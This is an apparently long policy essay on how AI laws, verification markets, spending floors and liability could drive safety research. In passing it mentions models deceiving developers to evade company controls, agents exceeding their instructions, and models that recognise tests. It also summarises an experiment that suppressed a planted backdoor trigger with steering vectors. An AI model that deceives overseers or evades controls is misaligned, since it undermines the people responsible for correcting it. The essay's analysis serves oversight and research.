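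The FRONTIER Act would go further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers of developer, and each higher tier has all the duties of the one below it. The revenue and spending figures cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | A public report on each new model; reports of critical safety incidents |
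| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | A published safety framework; a yearly audit of compliance with it; reports of catastrophic risks, including from models used only inside the company |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation of whether the precautions are adequate |

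The incidents that developers would have to report include a model deceiving its developer to get round the company's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers can report only the deception they detect, so the duty may create demand for detection methods. But a company that never looks for deception would have none to report. The independent assessment could counter this, because the verifier would examine how the company monitors risk.

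Congress may change the bill considerably. A discussion draft from June would have required every large frontier developer to have its precautions assessed every six months, but the July bill requires this kind of assessment only of the very large ones. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill and might proceed without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress.

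### Following a framework or having an adequate one

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit would also check whether developers follow their frameworks. If a developer promises in its framework to run a certain set of biology questions before each release, an auditor can confirm that it did. But if an employee then invents a better test, the developer gets no legal credit for using it. The new test may even cause trouble for the developer by revealing a danger that the old one missed. Precise promises are also easier to break than vague ones, so the developer's lawyers have reason to keep the framework vague.

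A duty to follow one's own framework can still hold a company to a promise that competition would tempt it to drop, such as OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its safety team. It can also spread methods invented by others. Developers under SB 53 must describe how they incorporate recognised standards and best practices, and according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025), a state department must recommend updates to the law every year. The FRONTIER Act would have a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them annually. Such provisions push developers to catch up with accepted practice but do not reward anyone for improving on it.

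Under a duty to have an adequate framework, a developer can fail an assessment even if it kept all its promises. Stronger safeguards help it pass, as do more convincing ways to show that they work. This gives the developer a reason to fund research on both, as long as the assessor can tell good evidence from bad.

The FRONTIER Act puts much of this incentive on the organisations that verify models. To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its proposed benchmarks, metrics and methods and explain how it would keep them up to date. The government would have to revoke the licence if new technology made the methods obsolete, or if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the second case, the organisation could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. Verifiers would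 therefore have good reason to look for problems and document them.

The bill's definition of "adequate" is weak because it lets large expected benefits justify large risks. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits would pass despite a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, since the expected loss is only $100 billion. A generous forecast of economic benefits might therefore help a developer pass more than a year of safety research would.

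California considered rewarding better methods but decided against it. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 covered both audits of compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard". The final text defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls needed to comply with state law. The state will still look for verifiers with expertise in assessing risk, but no developer has to use them.

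The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, so the duty becomes more demanding as the science improves, without a new law. The code of practice explains how to comply. But the duty also gives developers an incentive to withhold a tougher test, since publishing it may lead the regulator to expect everyone to use it. Companies that sell safety testing don't have this incentive, and could play the role in AI that catalyst suppliers such as Engelhard played in car emissions regulation.

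### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have a plan for creating such suppliers, first published in 2019. In their "regulatory market", the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. AI companies must hire a licensed regulator, but they may choose which one and may switch. The regulators can write rules, monitor their clients and impose fines. They can also build new tools. For example, a regulator of self-driving cars might analyse data from the vehicles to detect risky behaviour before it causes accidents.

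In this plan a private regulator that misses the government's target should lose its licence, so regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than on how much safety they deliver. One that finds a cheaper way to reach the target wins customers. Hadfield and Clark expect this prospect to attract investors, as well as engineers whom a government agency could not hire. They also expect private regulators to sell the same methods in several countries, which would spread research costs over more customers. Each country could set its own targets and license only regulators whose methods it trusts.

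Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as an example. The government would announce a date after which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It would start from the general principle that a licensed company's work should justify high confidence that even the best available attacks cannot make a model help non-state groups produce certain toxins. A panel of experts would decide what counts as high confidence and raise the standard as methods improved. Non-profit testing groups could then seek larger donations or become businesses with paying clients.

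One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and cite two past failures. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky investments while facing no formal government oversight and little liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had badly underfunded oversight and relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own work.

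Hadfield and Clark have several replies. The government would monitor results and could suspend or revoke licences. It would have to watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. Private regulators would also have a reason to expose rivals that cheated. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that these replies depend on the government being willing and able to check.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lenient report keeps a client worth $20 million in profit to the verifier, and that the verifier's licence is worth $200 million in future profit. Leniency is profitable unless it carries more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. If the government discovers bad reports only after a disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1%, the expected penalty is $2 million and the verifier gains by being lenient. If the government checks the work itself and catches one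 lenient report in five, the expected penalty is $40 million and leniency loses money. This example illustrates why the threat of revocation is weakest for catastrophic risk. A regulator of self-driving cars can count accidents every month, but a verifier of frontier models could do poor work for years before anyone noticed, much as the credit ratings looked sound until large numbers of borrowers defaulted together.

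Government checks can work when an independent measurement is available. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the reform combined these changes, the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. A technician also cannot repeat a measurement of catastrophic risk in the same way, but a government laboratory could rerun a sample of a verifier's tests and try attacks that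 the verifier had not tried.

The new laws and bills adopt only part of this remedy. SB 813 allows a verifier to accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result. But the verifier knows that it may still lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. AB 1405 prohibits auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during an audit. An earlier version would have prohibited them from taking one for 12 months afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose their own verifier, but verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and Congress's auditors would report on the market every year.

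Another problem is that verifiers would have few clients. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a certain type of AI. The FRONTIER Act would require only a handful of companies to undergo an adequacy assessment. A verifier with two clients would lose half its business if one left, which would make it hard to stay independent. If the law covered more developers, verifiers would depend less on each one, but smaller firms would also have to pay for assessments.

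Some supporters of independent verification have a stake in it. In 2025 the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that SB 813's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, hoped to become one of the bodies that the bill, as then drafted, would have created to certify AI. Fathom (2026) later praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers instead of fixing one test in law, but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism is well founded, because the Act's emergency powers begin only when a catastrophic risk is "present or impending", and a research programme started at that point would probably finish too late.

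### Access for outside researchers

A rule can also produce research by letting outsiders study systems that companies keep closed, even if the companies have no interest in that research. The EU's Digital Services Act has gone furthest in this direction. Article 40 allows approved researchers to request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern systemic risks, such as harm to minors or to elections, and the researchers must be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge.

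Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data under the EU's Digital Services Act since October 2025, but companies have resisted the Act's other access duties. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Act covers recommendation algorithms on large social networks, but it covers an AI developer only if the developer's service counts as a very large platform or search engine. It therefore helps mainly with present-day harms, and researchers cannot use it to find out whether an unreleased model would deceive its developer.

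Outsiders can test a public chatbot without special access, but many companies' terms of service prohibit attempts to bypass safeguards, and a company may close the account of someone who finds a flaw. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour, in which companies would promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. This protection requires few resources and leaves researchers free to choose their own questions. To distinguish researchers from attackers who claim to be doing research, the proposal relies on disclosure rules and independent review of suspended accounts.

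Criminal law sometimes obstructs safety testing. Creating sexual images of children is a crime in Britain, so anyone testing whether an image generator would produce them risked prosecution. The law against this present-day harm therefore held back research needed to prevent it. In November 2025 the British government proposed a narrow exemption for authorised testers, which could remove the obstacle.

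Testing a model through a chat window is limited because the tester cannot see inside it. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a solution that would not require companies to release their best models. Laboratories that released a frontier model would also have to release a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). They would train the analog on the same data, then on the large model's answers. They would have to release it one to three months after the frontier model, under a licence that lets anyone study it. Compliance would be voluntary for the first year. Upadhyay and colleagues work at Martian, an AI company, so they may have a commercial interest in access to such models.

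The idea depends on whether findings from a small model hold for a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment with a model that had a hidden "backdoor", a trigger phrase that set off harmful behaviour. Researchers found a steering vector, a pattern that suppressed the behaviour when added to the model's internal activity. They then translated the vector for larger models, including one with a different architecture. The trigger had worked almost every time in those models, but with the vector it worked less than 5% of the time. In another experiment, vectors from models with 1 or 3 billion parameters had the same effects in an 8-billion-parameter model as vectors made for it.

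These results are encouraging, but the larger models were at most about eight times the size of the smaller ones. Under the proposal, a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Some dangerous behaviour, such as carrying out a long plan or recognising a test, may not occur in the small model. Success with a backdoor that researchers planted is also weak evidence about behaviour that nobody planted.

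Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. That looks much too low if the analog must learn from the same data as the frontier model. The estimate includes 5,700 hours of processor time to train the analog from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.46 million hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, a model of the same size, on roughly 15 trillion words and word fragments. At the hourly price in the estimate, that would cost about $18 million, which a large developer could afford but which is not trivial. A cheaper analog would have to use a small part of the data, and might then resemble the frontier model less.

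Attackers could also use analogs, because if safety techniques transfer from the small model to the large one, methods of defeating safeguards may transfer too. The proposal allows for a security review before release, in which reviewers would have to weigh the value of research by thousands of outsiders against the help a public copy gives attackers. Companies already voluntarily release some small open models, which support a great deal of safety research. The mandate would add to this by pairing each small model with a particular frontier model, so that researchers could check how well their findings transferred.

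### Effects on developers so far

Developers had begun to publish safety frameworks before any of these laws required it. In May 2024 leading AI companies promised to do so in the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed. The legal duties resemble those promises, so the frameworks are poor evidence that legislation caused new work. The laws have affected what companies publish, however. Anthropic, for instance, released a separate compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The public and the regulator can use it to see what to expect, but writing it is compliance work rather than safety research.

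By mid-2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, though no law required them. According to CSIS, official concern grew sharply after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. In June the White House set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to new models. A study that credited SB 53 with the extra testing in 2026 would have to separate the law's effect from that of the alarm over Mythos.

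The timing of the laws may eventually help researchers test whether these duties create demand for new methods. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and California's rules for verifiers and auditors follow in 2028 and 2029. Researchers could use Delaney and Guest's review of company safety papers as a baseline, because it ends in July 2024, before any of these duties applied. If the duties are creating demand, later papers should include more work on the problems the laws raise, such as how well harmless laboratory tasks predict real danger. The increase should also be larger at companies that face an adequacy assessment than at those that only have to follow their own framework.

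## Requirements to spend a share of the budget on safety research

A duty to test a model leads to research only if existing tests fall short. Legislators could instead require the research directly by making developers spend a minimum share of their research budget or computing power on safety. In October 2026 Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced a bill to do this, the Frontier AI Safety Act. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* reports that major developers would have to devote a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification. The article does not give the percentage or say whether developers would measure it in money, staff or computing power.

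Becker cannot formally introduce the bill until legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The podcast host Wiblin describes two faster routes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. An urgency measure takes effect when signed but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

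Becker's bill may have to compete for attention with the governor's own plan. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California proposes, among other things, a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Wiblin explains that developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, reports that Newsom wants legislation passed before he leaves office. A cap alone would not produce safety research, since a company could use the freed chips to serve more customers. But the quarterly reports would supply some of the data needed to enforce a floor on safety research.

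### Earlier proposals and promises

In May 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Their article in *Science*, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, did not draft a legal minimum or derive the fraction from an estimate of the risk. Because the category included ethical use, it was broad enough to cover work on present-day harms such as bias.

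In July 2023, OpenAI promised its safety team "20% of the compute we've secured to date", over four years, for work on how to control systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never delivered the 20%. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the team's actual share at 1% to 2%.

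The words "secured to date" would have weakened the pledge even if OpenAI had kept it. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, later said it had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the pledge referred to capacity in use in 2023, a fifth of it was 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had two years later. A legal minimum would have to be a share of current computing power, or it would become trivial as the company grew.

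### What developers spend now

Developers rarely publish what they spend on safety research, so outsiders rely on indirect measures. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1% to 3% of AI publications concern safety. Such estimates sort papers by topic, so they don't measure spending. They also include university research and miss research that companies don't publish. The 1% to 2% figure in Arbel refers to computing power, and only for one team at one company. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI more powerful than in safety, which implies a safety share between well under 1% and about 9%.

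The research organisation Epoch AI estimated, mainly from press reports, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. A requirement to spend 1% of that on safety research would come to $50 million, and a 20% requirement would come to $1 billion. Legislators can't tell from these figures how far a given floor lies above current practice, so the reporting duty in Becker's bill might be worth having before anyone settles on a percentage.

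### What counts as safety research

A study of whether a model deceives its developer when it appears to be unmonitored is clearly safety research, and an attempt to make the model write code faster clearly is not, but much of a developer's work is harder to classify. Reducing a model's false statements protects people who ask for medical advice and also helps sell the product. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which then made chatbots commercially useful. Software that runs hundreds of alignment experiments automatically can run capability experiments too.

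A law could define safety research by its purpose, but auditors would have to rely on the developer's account of that purpose. A list of approved topics, such as interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings), would be easier to check, but work could qualify by its title alone, and the list would leave out ideas that came after it was written. A third option is to count only work that makes models safer without simply making them more capable.

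Richard Ren and colleagues tried to measure that difference in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each of dozens of language models, they combined the scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. This score was the first principal component, the weighted average that captures the most variation between models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the benchmark ranks the models in almost the same order as the capability score does.

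Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including well-known tests of truthfulness and ethical knowledge, correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could have improved its results on these by training a bigger model, without doing any safety research. Scores on benchmarks for bias and for flattering agreement with users had weak or negative correlations with capability, and more capable models scored worse on a test of hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues proposed defining safety research by goals that are empirically separable from general capability.

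As a legal definition, this would stop developers from claiming credit for gains that come from scale. But a regulator could apply it only after a project had produced results, and developers need to know in advance what will count. Much safety research is also meant to find problems, not to raise a score. And a high correlation across models does not show that a particular project was useless, because a more truthful model may still be safer.

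Better tests would help, such as the MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy. In this test, a neutral question establishes what a model believes, and the model is then put under pressure to state something else. Larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest, so a developer could not make progress on this test through size alone.

### A 20% floor met mostly by relabelling

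Suppose a developer spends 3% of its $10 billion research budget on genuine safety research, and a new law requires 20%. The developer might report the following breakdown, in which the proportions are invented but plausible.

| Reported as safety research | Amount | Share of budget | Would have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safety research | $300 million | 3% | Yes |
| Making answers more accurate and obedient | $700 million | 7% | Yes |
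| Content filters and protection against hackers | $400 million | 4% | Yes |
| Routine tests before release | $300 million | 3% | Yes |
| New safety research | $300 million | 3% | No |
| Total | $2 billion | 20% | |

Reported safety research has risen by $1.7 billion, but only $300 million of this is additional, or about 18%. The genuine share of the budget has doubled from 3% to 6%, which is a real gain but far from 20%. In general, with a floor f, an existing genuine share s, a relabelled share m that the verifier accepts, and a budget B,

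additional research = (f − s − m)·B

or zero if the result is negative. A 17% floor would therefore have produced nothing here, because the developer could have met it entirely with work it already did. With the floor at 20%, a verifier that rejected half of the relabelled work would raise the additional research to $1 billion. With the same lax verifier, a one-third floor would yield about $1.6 billion, since the developer would have run out of existing work to relabel. It would also have more reason to look for some.

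The developer can also shrink its total research budget. If it reclassifies $2 billion of its research as product development, the budget falls to $8 billion and the floor to $1.6 billion. Its existing and relabelled work comes to $1.7 billion, so it complies without any new safety research.

Tax credits face the same definition problem, and Arbel defends them against this worry. Arbel argues that companies already invest heavily in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would make no economic sense and could damage their reputations. That may hold for a small credit, but the developer in the example avoids $1.4 billion of new spending without diverting any money, just by describing its existing work differently.

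### Verifying the reports

A verifier would have to confirm both that the developer spent the money and that the work was safety research. Accountants can check the spending, but judging the work takes researchers who understand the field, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. At a hearing in the California Senate, Rif Saurous, who works for the non-profit evaluator METR, said that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. CalMatters reports that Newsom's expert panel suggested the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies do not choose them. This would be particularly useful for a spending floor, because deciding what counts as safety research often takes judgement, and a lenient verifier could save its client over a billion dollars.

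The verifier could draw a random sample of 100 projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its cost, and send them to scientists who did not know which company had submitted them. If the scientists judged 30 to be genuine safety research, the verifier could be 95% confident that between about 21% and 39% of the reported safety spending was genuine. For the developer above, which reported a safety share of 20%, that would mean a real share of 4% to 8%. This margin covers only sampling error, not disagreement among scientists over what counts as safety research, so regulators should test whether two panels classify the same projects the same way before imposing any fines.

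A spending requirement could also count only published work, so that outsiders could see whether the money had produced knowledge and rivals could use the results. Some findings, such as a new way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, are too dangerous to publish, so the verifier would have to read those in confidence.

### Money, staff or computing power

A required share for safety research is easiest to audit if it is measured in money, because companies already keep accounts. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would use AI development spending to help decide which developers it covers. Rep. Obernolte's office defends tying coverage to research investment as a way to spare smaller innovators. A minimum spending rule could use the same definition of AI development spending for the total from which the share is calculated.

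Developers set some of the prices in their own accounts, though. A developer that owns its data centres could double what it charges its safety team for chips, and so double its reported spending on them without running another experiment. Spending could also rise without more research if every developer had to hire safety researchers at once, because some of the money would go into higher pay for the same people.

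A staff quota would be less vulnerable to such pricing tricks, but a company could meet it by changing job titles or counting engineers who spend an afternoon a week on safety. Headcount also becomes a less useful measure of safety research as AI systems take over the work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes an open-ended safety project in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time.

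Computing power is harder to inflate with paperwork and, as Gan notes, easier for outsiders to observe. But logs record how long a chip ran, not what the work was for. A developer could meet the requirement by giving its safety team the oldest chips, counting the computing power used by filters that screen every customer's question, or running needlessly large experiments at the end of each quarter. Plenty of good safety research uses small models and needs additional staff more than additional chips, so a minimum for computing power alone could lead even an honest company to waste it.

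A combined rule would be harder to evade. It could set a floor on spending and a separate, lower floor on computing power, with the latter adjusted for chip quality and measured against current use. Wiblin argues that the law behind California's proposed cap must define AI research so that companies cannot avoid the cap by relabelling their work. A developer close to both limits would be tempted to falsely label an automated experiment as safety research, because doing so could help it both stay under the cap and meet the floor.

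### Moving resources after a threshold

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The following month the Institute for Progress proposed a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Only companies that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move staff and computing power away from that research and into making further automation safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading the use of existing AI.

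Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want any such intervention to cost little if the danger turns out to be small, and to avoid putting more cautious labs at a disadvantage. The conditional plan meets the first criterion well because labs don't have to shift any spending until there is evidence of a severe risk, whereas a permanent floor would impose costs from the start.

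The plan may produce no additional safety research, because a company that crossed a threshold could comply by using its chips to serve customers, which is probably the most profitable of the permitted choices. The plan may also act too late. The Institute for Progress considers a worst case in which large jumps in capability arrive every week or even every day, while hiring a research team can take months. The government would also need good data to notice that a company had crossed a threshold, yet Fist and colleagues oppose legally requiring companies to publish how far they have automated their research. They would instead require companies to disclose information about risk management and incidents.

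A legislature could combine the two ideas by setting a low permanent floor that rises when a company crosses a threshold. The floor would keep trained researchers and working methods in place, and companies would have to spend more only when the evidence justified it. State legislators have suggested another condition. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, asks companies to agree, with independent verification, to pace development until safety research catches up. This ties the speed of development to research results rather than to spending, but someone would have to decide when the research had caught up.

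### Equal burdens and wasted money

The best argument for a floor is that it would bind all competitors, which OpenAI's pledge could not do. Developers that comply honestly with a 20% floor must spend at least $1 on safety research for every $4 they spend on other research. This works like a 25% surcharge on capability research, and a one-third floor works like a 50% surcharge. The least careful companies would have to change most. Under the 20% floor, a company that now spends 3% on safety must shift 17% of its research budget, while one that spends 15% must shift only 5%.

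Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the industry to "invest more in safety" and then set standards for everyone, according to ITPro's *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the same conference that no new laws are necessary because companies should not release products they doubt. Huang's approach leaves competitive pressure unchanged, as does the voluntary 308-word safety pact that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026. David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, called the pact "no substitute for hard law" in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026).

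California can regulate companies that do business there, within limits, but it could do little to impose the spending floor on a foreign developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. The leading American companies are ahead of those developers, so the floor would still cover the main competitors. If their lead were small, though, they would find the floor harder to bear and would have a strong argument for repeal.

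Firms can also treat a minimum as a target. India's Companies Act of 2013 required large firms to spend at least 2% of their profits on social causes or explain why they had not. Dharmapala and Khanna found in 2018 that firms spending less than 2% increased their spending, while large firms that had been spending more cut back. If a minimum for safety research were set too low, the most careful AI developers could cut back too.

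The main objection is that a spending minimum rewards spending regardless of results. A developer that found a cheap way to make its models safe would still have to spend the full 20%, while one that wasted the money would comply. A comparable rule has required American health insurers since 2011 to spend at least 80% or 85% of premiums on medical care and improving its quality. Cicala, Lieber and Marone (2019) found that insurers below the minimum reached it through higher medical costs, while premiums did not fall. Jaffe and Palmer's finding that compliance costs raised research spending but not patents also supports this objection.

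Supporters can answer that regulators have no reliable measure of catastrophic risk, so they cannot yet require results and for now may have to require spending on research instead. This answer is most convincing for exploratory research, such as work on designs that are safe from the start, because liability does not encourage it. It is weak for work on accuracy or filters, which companies already have commercial reasons to fund.

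It also suggests a smaller and stricter floor. Suppose that $100 million of the example developer's existing safety research is exploratory, and that the law requires it to spend 5% of its budget, or $500 million, on exploratory research, with independent scientists deciding what qualifies. Work on current products would no longer count, so relabelling would be much harder. The developer would have to add $400 million, more than the $300 million that the loose 20% floor produced. It could take up to $200 million of that from its other safety research, so the law would also have to prevent such cuts.

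## Liability and insurance

A company can meet a spending requirement with research that doesn't improve safety. Under liability, the company sets its own research budget but pays damages when its product injures someone, so research is worth as much to the company as the damages it helps avoid. How much research this produces depends on what an injured person has to prove.

### Negligence and strict liability

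Under negligence, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives two examples of strict liability: people who blast with dynamite or keep a pet tiger must compensate anyone they injure.

Suppose a chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. A filter that every competitor already uses costs $2 million and cuts the chance to 1%. A $4 million research project would cut it to 0.5%, reducing expected harm by another $5 million a year. Under negligence, a company that installs the filter has probably taken reasonable care and expects to pay nothing in damages, so the project saves it nothing. Under strict liability, the company still expects to pay $10 million a year after installing the filter, and the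 project would save it half of that.

Negligence law can even discourage a company from researching better precautions, because success would prove that a better precaution exists and courts might then expect the company to use it. Judges have tried to counter this. In a 1973 asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. But the injured person must then show what the missing tests would have found, which is difficult if nobody has run them.

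Strict liability can also affect how long a company keeps looking for a safer design. Daughety and Reinganum (1992), in *Product Safety*, treat research as a series of draws from a range of possible safety levels. In a simple version with invented numbers, each new design costs $2 million, and its expected harm is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100 million. If the best design so far has an expected harm of z million dollars and the company bears a share λ of it, one more attempt saves the company on average

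λ·z²/200

million dollars. The company stops when this falls below 2. If it bears 40% of the harm, it accepts any design with an expected harm below about $32 million, and tries three designs on average. If it bears all of the harm, it holds out for one below $20 million and tries five.

American courts call their rule for defective products strict, but the injured person usually has to prove a defect, and many courts also ask them to show that the company could have used a safer design. If nobody has invented one, the company may win. The rule therefore falls short of its original rationale, which was that responsibility should lie wherever it most effectively reduces the danger. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts this argument by Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court.

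### Charging for catastrophes through ordinary cases

Strict liability fails if the harm is so large that nobody could pay for it, or if nobody is left to sue. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. Weil proposes using punitive damages, which courts normally add to compensation to punish malicious or reckless conduct, to make developers pay for risk. If an AI system caused an ordinary injury in a way that could have been far worse, its developer would pay both for the injury and for having risked a catastrophe.

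Let p be the probability of catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and n the number of ordinary cases that the same danger can be expected to cause. The extra charge in each case is

p·H/n

If the probability of catastrophe, p, is 1 in 10,000 and the harm it would cause, H, is $10 trillion, the expected harm is $1 billion. With 100 expected cases, the developer pays $10 million in punitive damages in each, on top of compensation. A $300 million research programme that halved both the risk of catastrophe and the number of ordinary cases would save the developer $500 million in punitive damages, so it would be worth funding.

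The charge per case is very sensitive to p. A jury would charge $100 million if it put p at 1 in 1,000, and $1 million if it put p at 1 in 100,000. AI experts' estimates of p differ by more than that. The size of the harm matters as much. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, $10 trillion represents a million deaths. Human extinction would come to $80 quadrillion, and the same formula would give $80 billion per case, which hardly any company could pay even once. The formula must also count only the cases that end in a payment. If only one victim in five sues and wins, the charge must rise from $10 million to $50 million.

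The assumption that matters most for research is that preventing ordinary cases also prevents the catastrophe. Suppose that a filter stops 10% of the ordinary cases, which saves the developer $100 million, but lowers the risk of catastrophe by only 5%, which is worth $50 million. The developer is then overpaid for the filter. The correct charge is

ε·p·H/n

where ε is the percentage fall in catastrophic risk that comes with each 1% fall in ordinary cases. With this filter ε is 0.5 and the charge is $5 million. If the filter does nothing about the catastrophe, the charge should be zero.

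Weil accepts this limit and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of reducing the ordinary harm also reduce the uninsurable one. Weil concedes that companies might otherwise eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings while leaving the catastrophic risk almost unchanged, and wants the formula to give heavy weight to the link between the two. Estimating that link is itself safety research, since it means finding out, for instance, whether training that stops an AI agent from exceeding its instructions in office work also restrains it when the stakes are higher. In one post from the *Post series on “Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI”*, Weil asks technical safety researchers to help with such problems.

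American law is far from this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as obstacles. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so a $10 million charge would normally require a victim with more than $1 million in losses. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem of developers imposing risks on other people. That is true in principle, but courts would have to estimate p and ε, which neither they nor regulators can do yet.

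### Liability and research in other industries

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined how American manufacturers' expected liability costs in the early 1980s related to their research intensity (research spending as a share of sales) and the new products they introduced. Higher liability costs were associated with more innovation when those costs were low to moderate, and with less when they were very high. At the average level, liability raised research intensity by 15%, so a firm that would have spent 2% of its sales on research spent 2.3%. However, firms with high and low liability costs may differ in other ways, and the 15% increase includes research unrelated to safety.

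Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have used sudden changes in liability risk to study its effect on innovation. One such change began with a jaw implant that failed in many patients. The manufacturer went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost every case, but its legal costs far exceeded what it had earned from the sales. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while patents on the suppliers' own polymers did not change significantly.

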